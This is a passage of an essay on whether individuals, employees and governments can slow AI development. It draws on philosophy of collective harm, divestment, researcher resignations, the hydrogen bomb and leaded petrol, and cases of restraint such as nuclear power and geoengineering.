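which is the same as if the butcher had ordered a new chicken for every customer. The size of the order doesn't matter, because a larger order is proportionally less likely to depend on one purchase. Parfit (1981) made a similar point about voting. If a vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and 340 million people would gain from the better candidate, its expected benefit is 3.4 times what the average American gains.

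The sum works only if the chance is as large as Kagan assumes. He admits that a shopper who knew that exactly 66 other chickens would sell that day could buy the 67th without affecting the order. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that the expected effect of one purchase can be much smaller than its average share of the harm. Real suppliers keep spare stock and throw some of it away, so one more sale may only reduce the waste. Norcross replies that complicated supply chains don't undermine the expected-value argument. He is right that complexity alone doesn't make the expected effect zero, but it does make the effect harder to estimate.

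Kagan argues that even a harm that seems to build up imperceptibly must include at least one step the victim can feel. He imagines a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each supposedly adding too little current to feel. With no switches on, the victim says "no" when asked about pain. If no switch changed how the victim felt, the answer would still be "no" with all thousand on, when the pain is in fact terrible. At least one switch must therefore change how the victim feels, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

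In her 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky argued that the boundary between levels of harm can be vague, so that no single act moves the victim across it. She made the same point about overfishing, since there may be no exact number of fish at which a population stops being healthy. But the number of fish alive next year is not vague in the way that "healthy" is. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) concludes that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument without showing that its conclusion was wrong. Human extinction is hardly a vague outcome. If enough small contributions can cause it, Kagan's picture of a small chance of a very large harm fits it better than the torture machine does.

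Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that an act can help without making a difference. Many voters believe this about their vote when they support a candidate who will win or lose regardless. She thinks people still have a duty to refrain, but an imperfect one, which requires them to refrain often enough over time rather than on every occasion. On this view, one Sunday drive isn't wrong, but driving every Sunday without a thought for the climate might be.

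In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) is less sympathetic to people who refuse only to avoid taking part in harm themselves. She uses an example from Parfit in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop. If a pint is useless, a donor who only wants to express solidarity could keep the water and hold up a banner instead. Similarly, someone who cancels an AI subscription as a protest needs a reason to think that cancelling does more than a public letter would.

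The effect of a small contribution is easier to estimate for carbon than for AI. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, and the damage tends to grow faster than the temperature, so a tonne's average share of the harm is a reasonable guide to what it adds. If the philosopher John Nolt's estimate of the harm from emissions is right, a 25-mile drive causes somebody about six hours of serious harm. No comparable relationship links dollars spent on AI to the chance of extinction, so estimating the effect of one AI subscription from its share of the total is a guess.

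### What fossil fuel divestment achieved

Divestment means selling investments in an industry, or refusing to buy them, because of the harm it does. By 2023, about 1,600 institutions with total assets of over $40 trillion had promised to divest from at least some fossil fuels. Fossil fuel shares were only a small part of those assets.

When a pension fund sells shares in an oil company, another investor buys them and the company's bank balance stays the same. The sale hurts the company only if it raises the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding it. That can happen because the remaining investors have to hold more oil shares than they would like and want to be paid for the extra risk. If the shares are about as volatile as the whole market, standard finance theory puts the extra return at roughly

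*P* × *d* × *f*/(1 − *f*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

where *P* is the extra return that shares pay over safe bonds, *d* is the industry's share of the market, *f* is the share of money that divests, and *ρ* is the correlation between the industry's shares and the rest of the market. Suppose *P* is 6%, *d* is 5%, *ρ*² is one half and a fifth of all money divests. The cost of capital then rises by about 0.04 percentage points, which would hardly stop anyone from drilling a profitable well.

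Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen reached a similar result in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. They calculated that investors who shun an industry would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise its cost of capital by over one percentage point. They also found no detectable effect on prices when companies gained or lost a good rating for social responsibility. An earlier study of the campaign against apartheid found that divestment had little visible effect on the value of companies with business in South Africa.

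Refusing new loans seems to work better than selling existing shares. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that had adopted policies to withdraw from coal. Coal companies that relied on these banks borrowed less and were more likely to close plants, so other lenders did not fully replace the money. But Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that the most polluting companies tend to become dirtier when their financing costs rise, probably because cleaner equipment takes years to pay off.

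AI companies might be easier to hurt this way than oil companies. With *d* at 30% instead of 5%, the same formula gives an increase of about 0.23 points. That is still tiny compared with the profits AI investors hope for, but AI companies need outside money for data centres, so a refusal by large lenders could slow construction. Buying newly issued shares or bonds also funds a company more directly than buying an index fund.

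Divestment may do more through reputation and law than through its direct financial effects. In 2013 Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury, then at Oxford, reviewed earlier campaigns over tobacco, apartheid, Darfur and other causes. They expected the direct financial effects on fossil fuel companies to be small and the stigma to matter more, and found that nearly every campaign they reviewed had led to restrictive legislation. This suggests that the campaigns helped, but the public anger behind them could have produced the laws anyway. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman examined about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. They found that more moderate ideas, such as a carbon tax, gained ground in the debate as the divestment campaign spread, though this isn't evidence that the law changed.

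Consumer boycotts show a similar pattern. Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that about a quarter of those that attracted national media attention won some concession. Media coverage predicted success better than the number of people who signed up. A critic of AI who quietly cancels a subscription therefore gives up most of the possible effect. Publicly promoting an AI contest may also do more harm than one would expect from the money involved, which makes danielw's case against public promotion much stronger than the arithmetic that came with it.

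The LessWrong users also disagreed about whether AI has any equivalent of cheap solar power. One thought it had none, so investors would find AI harder to abandon than fossil fuels. danielw pointed out that AI often replaces ordinary software or junior staff, so customers can usually go back to those. Many can for now, but no cleaner industry would profit from AI's decline as solar companies profited from coal's, so a campaign against AI would lack that source of support.

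### Employees, whose skills are scarcer than money

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, went to Los Alamos in early 1944 to work on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He hated the idea of such a weapon but feared that Germany would get one first, and hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb programme, he no longer had a reason to be there, so he left.

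Hardly anybody followed Rotblat out of the Manhattan Project. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work and wanted to leave the argument about its use until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, about seven months after he left, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it. His departure could not have persuaded many people either, because he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going after security officers wrongly suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union.

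Joseph Rotblat had far more influence after he left the Manhattan Project. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organization in 1995. His departure proves, as is often said, that one person can refuse, but the refusal itself changed very little. Its main value was that it freed a physicist with inside knowledge to campaign for decades.

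An AI researcher has more leverage than an investor because skilled researchers are scarce. Another investor's $2,000 can fully replace the $2,000 an objector withholds, but the next-best researcher may be noticeably worse. If one engineer would speed up a project by ten days and the replacement would speed it up by nine, refusing the job delays the project by one day. The gap may be much wider for a few exceptional people, such as the researcher Meta tried hard to hire.

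The effect of leaving also depends on the kind of work a person does. An engineer who leaves a team that makes models more capable probably slows AI a little, but a safety researcher who leaves may only make the same model less safe. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, publicly complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic to do similar work. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, which added another company competing to develop AI.

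Employees also share responsibility in a way that drivers don't. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's view that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in its joint project. The staff of an AI company have a joint project, unlike millions of drivers, so an engineer is more accountable than a customer for what the company builds. This doesn't settle whether the engineer should leave, since Kutz also thinks people can be accountable for a harm without having done anything wrong.

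A resignation can achieve more when it is public and involves a sacrifice. Jacob Coxon's post reached far more people than Rotblat could have by staying silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. In 2025, California passed a law that protects employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic dangers. The letter may have helped the law pass, though legislators had other reasons to act.

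Employees have the most power when many of them threaten to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and over 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless he came back, which he did within five days. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so their threat was believable and they had little to lose by leaving. That offer also limits what people who want to slow AI can learn from the episode, because employees who moved to Microsoft would have kept building it.

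In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. The protest changed Google's conduct for seven years, but it did not stop the military from getting the technology.

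Researchers at rival companies would have to act together to get around substitution. Signing a letter like the one of July 2026 doesn't require anyone to stop work, but a conditional pledge would, once enough people had joined. Suppose 200 researchers at each leading company promised to stop making models more capable once 200 at every other company had promised the same. Nobody would give up anything until the last company reached its number, and then all the companies would lose people they could not quickly replace. Employers could dismiss early signatories, so an independent body would need to keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. The pledge would also have to be made while companies still need human researchers.

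## Technologies that went ahead despite warnings: the hydrogen bomb and leaded petrol

In October 1949 eight scientists jointly advised the American government not to build a hydrogen bomb, but it built one anyway. They had far more influence than Joseph Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project alone and without telling his colleagues why. Public health experts warned against putting lead in petrol in the 1920s, but leaded petrol was used for most of the century. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union drove the development of the hydrogen bomb, while no foreign enemy forced anyone to sell leaded petrol. Comparing the two therefore helps to separate the effects of rivalry from those of profit.

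### The failure of international control

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its atomic bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the bombs first and arrange inspections afterwards.

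Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while only the United States had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before it could check whether the Soviet Union was arming. A better draft would probably have failed too. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Stalin suspected the Americans of trying to make their monopoly permanent and would have refused even if the plan had kept the veto. He had made a Soviet bomb his government's highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

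The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That November, the American delegate complained at the United Nations' *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949) that he had listened in vain for a new Soviet proposal.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, uses a fission bomb to make hydrogen atoms fuse. Its designers can make it more powerful by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, so its power has no natural limit. After the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build one. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, was their chairman.

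The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present opposed it, because they saw the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians in vast numbers and knew of no peaceful use for it. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, since they also asked for more atomic bombs for battlefield use.

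Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that an American programme would not deter it from trying, and that the American stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super as effectively as an American Super could. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. Countries could detect a breach of the pledge, because nobody could be confident in a design without exploding it, and the explosion would be detectable, as the Soviet atomic test had just been.

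The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal (1949) set out their views for President Truman in *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. One of the three opponents, the physicist Henry Smyth, pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to build at full speed. The two commissioners in the minority, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and build the weapon if that failed.

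### The case for building it

Edward Teller, the physicist who would warn the oil industry about melting ice caps ten years later, was the Super's leading advocate. He had told Fermi in 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, only delay it by some years. This inevitability claim was right about the capability, but a delay of some years could have mattered a good deal, since Stalin died in 1953.

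In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds, so if the United States renounced it, the Soviet Union might be the only country to have it. He also thought Moscow would not believe an American promise, and that reversing the decision in a crisis could look like preparation for war. He also corrected one of the opponents' warnings. The commission had told Truman that about ten Supers might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, but newer studies had put the number at many hundreds.

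The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. The scientists largely accepted the point about restraint. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the United States would lose by holding back alone, which also matters in the race models. The scientists thought it would lose little because it already had atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs didn't explain what a Soviet Super could achieve that those bombs could not deter, but Dean argued that a Soviet monopoly might shake the confidence of America's allies in Western Europe.

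### Truman's decision

Domestic politics made it hard for Truman to wait. A congressional committee was preparing to act within weeks, and the commissioners warned him that if he said nothing, leaks and inflammatory speeches would shape the public debate. On 31 January 1950, Truman wrote to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, directing the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman*, 1950). In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

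The National Security Council's *NSC 68* records that Truman's advisers had wondered whether studying the feasibility of a hydrogen bomb would prejudge the larger decision about making the weapon. It largely did, because the only way to find out whether the bomb would work was to build one and set it off.

Nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb when Truman decided to pursue one in January 1950. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, describe the weapon as "uninvented" at that point. Teller's original design didn't seem to work. In the spring of 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel.

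Oppenheimer stopped resisting after that. At a government hearing in 1954, he called the new design "technically sweet" and said that when people see something like that, they build it and only afterwards argue about what to do with it. The attraction of an elegant solution would have been just as strong without a Soviet rival. It helps explain why reluctant scientists joined in, but not why Truman had approved the work more than a year before the new design. Oppenheimer was defending his loyalty at the hearing, so he had reason to present his change of mind as a technical matter.

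These were the main tests that followed. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 0.015 megatons.

| Date | Country | Device | Megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first with the Teller–Ulam design | 10 |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large fission bomb | 0.5 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer cake", part fusion but mostly fission | 0.4 |
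| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a version that aircraft could carry after small changes | 15 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet bomb with a design like Teller and Ulam's | 1.6 |

### Whether the Soviet Union would have held back

Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that intelligence from the United States first interested Soviet officials in the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, took no action. According to *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Beria asked for draft decrees only after Truman's announcement. Stalin signed them in late February 1950. Beria wrote in his covering letter that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy was going to have one.

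This is good evidence that Truman's decision sped up the Soviet programme, but not that Stalin would have gone without the hydrogen bomb if Truman had held back. Beria had been busy with the first atomic test, but two Soviet teams had been studying hydrogen bombs since 1948, and Andrei Sakharov had already thought of the "layer cake" design. Sakharov, who later became the country's best-known dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as either a trick or a weakness. Holloway also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated, given Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality", according to a summary of Holloway's book in Amok Dispatch.

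Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, was hardly a natural opponent of the hydrogen bomb. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he considered what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its powerful 1955 bomb on the actual date. The United States, having started a crash programme after the layer cake test of 1953, would have reached the same point between September 1955 and April 1956. It would have been at most a few months behind, with a much larger stock of fission bombs and the King bomb for any target that needed a very large explosion.

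York thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have taken until 1957 or 1958, partly because it would have had no fallout from Mike to study. Evidence from Russian archives weakens this part of his argument, because Soviet designers learned nothing useful from Mike and officials weren't even sure that it had been a hydrogen bomb. Bravo seems to have had more effect, because it showed that a far more powerful design existed and Soviet aircraft collected its debris. But Wellerstein and Geist argue that work on the layer cake also helped Soviet scientists find that design. If it did, they might have found the design almost as soon without any American test.

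York's conclusion about security holds even if the Soviet delay would have been short. The Joint Chiefs were probably right that Stalin would not have matched American restraint, but that restraint would have harmed the United States much less than they feared. It might also have postponed the most powerful bombs until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms control more seriously, were in office. York thought the chance of an agreement between them was much less than even, but that the small risk was worth taking.

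No agreement has abolished the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union suspended its tests in 1958, but Khrushchev decided to resume them in 1961, as the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* recounts. That October, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. A 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and about 15,000 by 2018.

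### How lead got into petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. Carmakers could then build engines that got more out of each gallon. Midgley already knew that ethanol also stopped knock, but it had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel by volume, compared with less than a thousandth for tetraethyl lead. General Motors could also patent the use of lead, whereas anyone could make ethanol.

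Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922, the US Surgeon General asked the chairman of General Motors whether lead from exhausts would endanger the public. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at the company, replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted that nobody had tested this. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon) formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive.

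In October 1924 the lead additive for petrol poisoned dozens of workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and five died after hallucinations and convulsions. By the following spring it had killed about fifteen workers, including those at other plants. New York and several other cities banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales.

The Surgeon General held a one-day conference on leaded petrol in May 1925, where an Ethyl executive called the additive a gift of God. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed the danger. The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, in about seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that slower harm might appear later and asked for continued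 research at public expense. Congress didn't fund any, and sales resumed in 1926.

The industry paid for research instead. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. For about forty years it did much of the influential American research on lead and health. Kehoe held that lead was natural in the body, that it did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, and that anyone who disagreed had to prove him wrong. American health officials now follow up any child with more than 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. His evidence that lead was natural included measurements from Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic but ate from lead-glazed pottery.

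Exxon later had accurate climate research and contradicted it in public. The lead companies had less evidence to contradict, because they funded much of the research on lead and few other scientists were looking for harm at low doses.

### How lead came out again

Clair Patterson, the geochemist who first measured the age of the Earth accurately, began studying lead pollution because stray lead kept contaminating his rock samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He later found that lead in Greenland's snow had risen steeply since the 1930s. He lost his oil industry funding, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

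In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their milk teeth with 100 who had low levels. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests, after allowing for differences between the children's families. Two psychologists who had given evidence for the lead industry later helped bring a complaint of scientific misconduct against Needleman. Investigators found mistakes but no misconduct, and other studies supported his result.

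By then the American phase-out had begun, mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters and not to protect children's health. Carmakers needed the converters to meet new limits on smog, so most new cars from 1975 required unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency had also ordered cuts in lead on health grounds, and Ethyl sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled five to four that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. In 1985 the agency calculated that a much tighter limit would cost about $600 million the following year and bring benefits worth several times as much. It cut the permitted lead by about 90%. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

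Americans' average blood lead fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Scott Grosse and his colleagues estimated in 2002 that this made preschool children's IQ 2.2 to 4.7 points higher than it would have been. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield estimated that phasing out leaded petrol worldwide prevents 1.2 million early deaths and brings about $2.4 trillion in benefits each year. These global figures are much less certain than the measured fall in blood lead, because they extend results from a few countries to all the others and assign monetary values to IQ and crime.

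Poorer countries took longest to phase out leaded petrol. In 2010 Innospec, a British-based maker of the additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia to delay the switch to unleaded petrol. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, almost a century after Midgley's discovery. Many small aircraft were still burning leaded fuel at that time.

The United States could have avoided most of this harm on its own. A 1925 ban on leaded petrol would have applied equally to every American oil company and given no foreign power a military advantage. Ethanol was available as an alternative, and one company, Amoco, sold unleaded high-grade petrol for decades. The companies that profited from lead were few and well organized, and most of the people it harmed didn't know about it.

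### Which case AI resembles

The uncertainty about AI's dangers is more like the uncertainty about lead in 1925 than that about the hydrogen bomb. Truman's scientific advisers could predict the bomb's effects quite well and mainly doubted whether it would work. AI systems already work, but people disagree about the harm they will do later. Henderson faced a similar problem with lead, because he had to infer the unknown effects of small doses from the known effects of large ones. Like Ethyl, AI companies control access to their most advanced products and so to much of the evidence, but many of their employees, unlike Ethyl's, are publicly alarmed.

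The gains from AI also resemble those from leaded petrol. Companies sell AI to customers who find it useful, whereas the Super's only buyers were governments. The advisers could therefore ask the United States to give up the Super without asking the public to give up anything.

Neither precedent matches how the power to stop frontier AI is divided. Washington could regulate American AI companies much as it eventually regulated Ethyl, but it would also have to consider China, as Truman had to consider the Soviet Union. Applying York's analysis to AI would mean estimating how much the United States would lose if it held back and China didn't, and how quickly it could catch up. The United States could safely hold back in 1950 because its atomic bombs were an adequate deterrent. A country that fell behind in AI would have no such protection if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive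 advantage. If it didn't, racing ahead could repeat the Joint Chiefs' mistake of overestimating the danger of falling behind.

Fermi and Rabi's pledge would be harder to copy for AI. A hydrogen bomb needed a test that other countries could detect from thousands of miles away, but a company can train and test an AI model inside an ordinary-looking data centre, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips instead. Truman's feasibility study is a closer parallel. Amodei has argued that researchers needed more capable models to learn about dangerous behaviour, but if building a system is the only way to find out whether it is dangerous, research into the danger also produces the system.

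Oil refiners replaced lead with substitutes that let drivers use their cars as before. Superintelligence has no such substitute, but existing AI models may be good enough for most purposes, as the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 thought fission bombs were. Those advisers supported building more fission bombs, and their position resembles that of people today who accept current AI models but oppose superintelligence.

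The harm from leaded petrol was gradual and largely stopped growing once people stopped burning it, so a country could act fifty years late and still protect its next generation of children. This offers some reassurance about AI's slower harms, such as the spread of misinformation, but not about a sudden loss of control. The hydrogen bomb could also do sudden and irreversible damage, and fear of retaliation has helped limit its use, but a threat to retaliate would not deter an accident with an AI system.

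Leaded petrol disproves the claim that a harmful technology persists only when rivals force each other to use it, and the hydrogen bomb disproves the claim that governments go ahead only because nobody influential has objected. These two cases can't show how often people ignore warnings about technology, because anyone who looks for warnings that were both correct and ignored will find some. To estimate the frequency, a historian would have to list the warnings that experts gave in some period, without knowing how each one turned out, and then count how many were right and how many were heeded. The list would include mistaken warnings, such as the warning about atmospheric pollution from ten hydrogen bombs.

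## Technologies that were restrained

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a feasible technology, or to delay it, despite a strong incentive to proceed. The definition excludes machines that never worked and products that nobody wanted to buy. Governments built the hydrogen bomb and companies sold leaded petrol despite good warnings, but Italy had shut all its nuclear power stations by 1990, and nobody has shown that they have cloned a human being.

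It can be hard to tell restraint from commercial failure. British Airways and Air France retired the supersonic airliner Concorde in 2003 because ticket sales had fallen and maintenance was expensive. But restraint had helped to make Concorde unprofitable. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, mainly because of sonic booms, and the ban closed most American routes.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed such cases in an essay for Verfassungsblog, *Paths Untaken* (2022). His longer list has about 160 candidates, though he says many need further analysis. Some delays were unintentional. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other technologies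 were restrained deliberately, including nuclear weapons. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

Maas finds many causes, including cost, infighting between officials, treaty commitments and real fear of the risks. Only some of his cases fit the definition above, and a few of his explanations look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. But early electric cars also had a short range because of their batteries, and buyers who chose petrol cars because they were more useful were not exercising restraint.

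Maas also argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. They remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but mostly forget the ones that nobody built, and historians may later assume that those would never have worked. This is plausible, but people also forget many of the warnings about technologies that went ahead, so it's hard to say which way the record is biased. In a forum version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, he adds that the history doesn't show that restraint on AI would be easy or wise.

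### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for narrower cases, in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A drug company that drops a product because it wouldn't sell would not count. The aim is to learn when ethical concerns, or risks to other people, can outweigh a large and concrete reward. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the project's three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials.

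Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of spraying at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly a thousand times as much by mid-century. A large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year. No country has tried it. Until 2006, a taboo among scientists kept publications to one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke it, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Most climate scientists opposed outdoor experiments, environmental groups campaigned against particular ones, and both attempts to start one between 2010 and early 2023 failed.

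Heninger thinks the risks of spraying are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, ask whether spraying could be more dangerous than the warming. If a war interrupted the spraying after several decades, the warming it had prevented would return within years. A government that decided against spraying because it feared this would happen to its own people would be acting out of self-interest, so geoengineering may not fit AI Impacts' criteria very well.

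The restraint is also weakening. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) noted that advocates were increasingly presenting geoengineering as an emergency remedy. That year, a British research agency funded small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and expose them to the disease instead of waiting for them to catch it. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. A campaign group found 38,000 willing people in 166 countries, but the first COVID-19 challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines. In the United States, ethics boards can block a trial. Congress required these boards in 1974, after scandals such as one at the Willowbrook School, where researchers had infected mentally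 disabled children with hepatitis. A board can expect blame if it approves a fatal trial but gets little credit for speeding up a vaccine.

It is very uncertain how many lives earlier vaccines would have saved. Heninger spread America's pandemic deaths evenly over 25 months and estimated that having the vaccines two months earlier would have saved about 100,000 lives. When he instead compared death rates before and after the vaccines arrived, his estimate was 20,000. Both figures assume that factories could have delivered the doses two months earlier.

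It's also unclear who was tempted. Heninger thought Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by finishing sooner. His colleague Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, was less sure, because demand for vaccines would not have changed much in two months. Korzekwa calls this kind of uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

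### Nuclear power

The incentive to build nuclear reactors is easier to identify than the incentive to pursue geoengineering, because the country that builds them gets the electricity. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Still, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of voters rejected new reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023.

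The United States never banned nuclear power nationally. Local protests stopped some plants, such as one at Bodega Bay in California in the 1960s, and grew into national organizations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Companies completed only two of the reactors they started between 1978 and early 2023, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

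In a case study with the same main title as the one on geoengineering, AI Impacts calculates what the United States gave up. If it switched a fifth of its electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power that cost $20 less per megawatt-hour, it would save

800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, or about 2,000 if nuclear power replaced gas instead of coal. The $20 figure is the weak point because it assumes that looser regulation would let American companies build reactors about as cheaply as South Korean ones. Power from new American reactors cost $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, compared with $44 to $73 for gas, according to one estimate from 2020.

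American companies stopped building reactors partly for reasons other than regulation. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly, and high interest rates made reactors more expensive, since their main cost is construction. Costs also rose in France, where the government wanted reactors, though more gradually. American rules and protests therefore probably explain only part of the increase in America. Korzekwa adds that because companies built fewer plants, they learned less about how to build them cheaply. As with Concorde, restraint may have made nuclear power uneconomic, which would make it hard to distinguish restraint from commercial failure.

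Germany is a clearer case because its reactors already existed. In a study that Heninger cites, the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, did $1.8 billion of climate damage and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. They valued the benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion.

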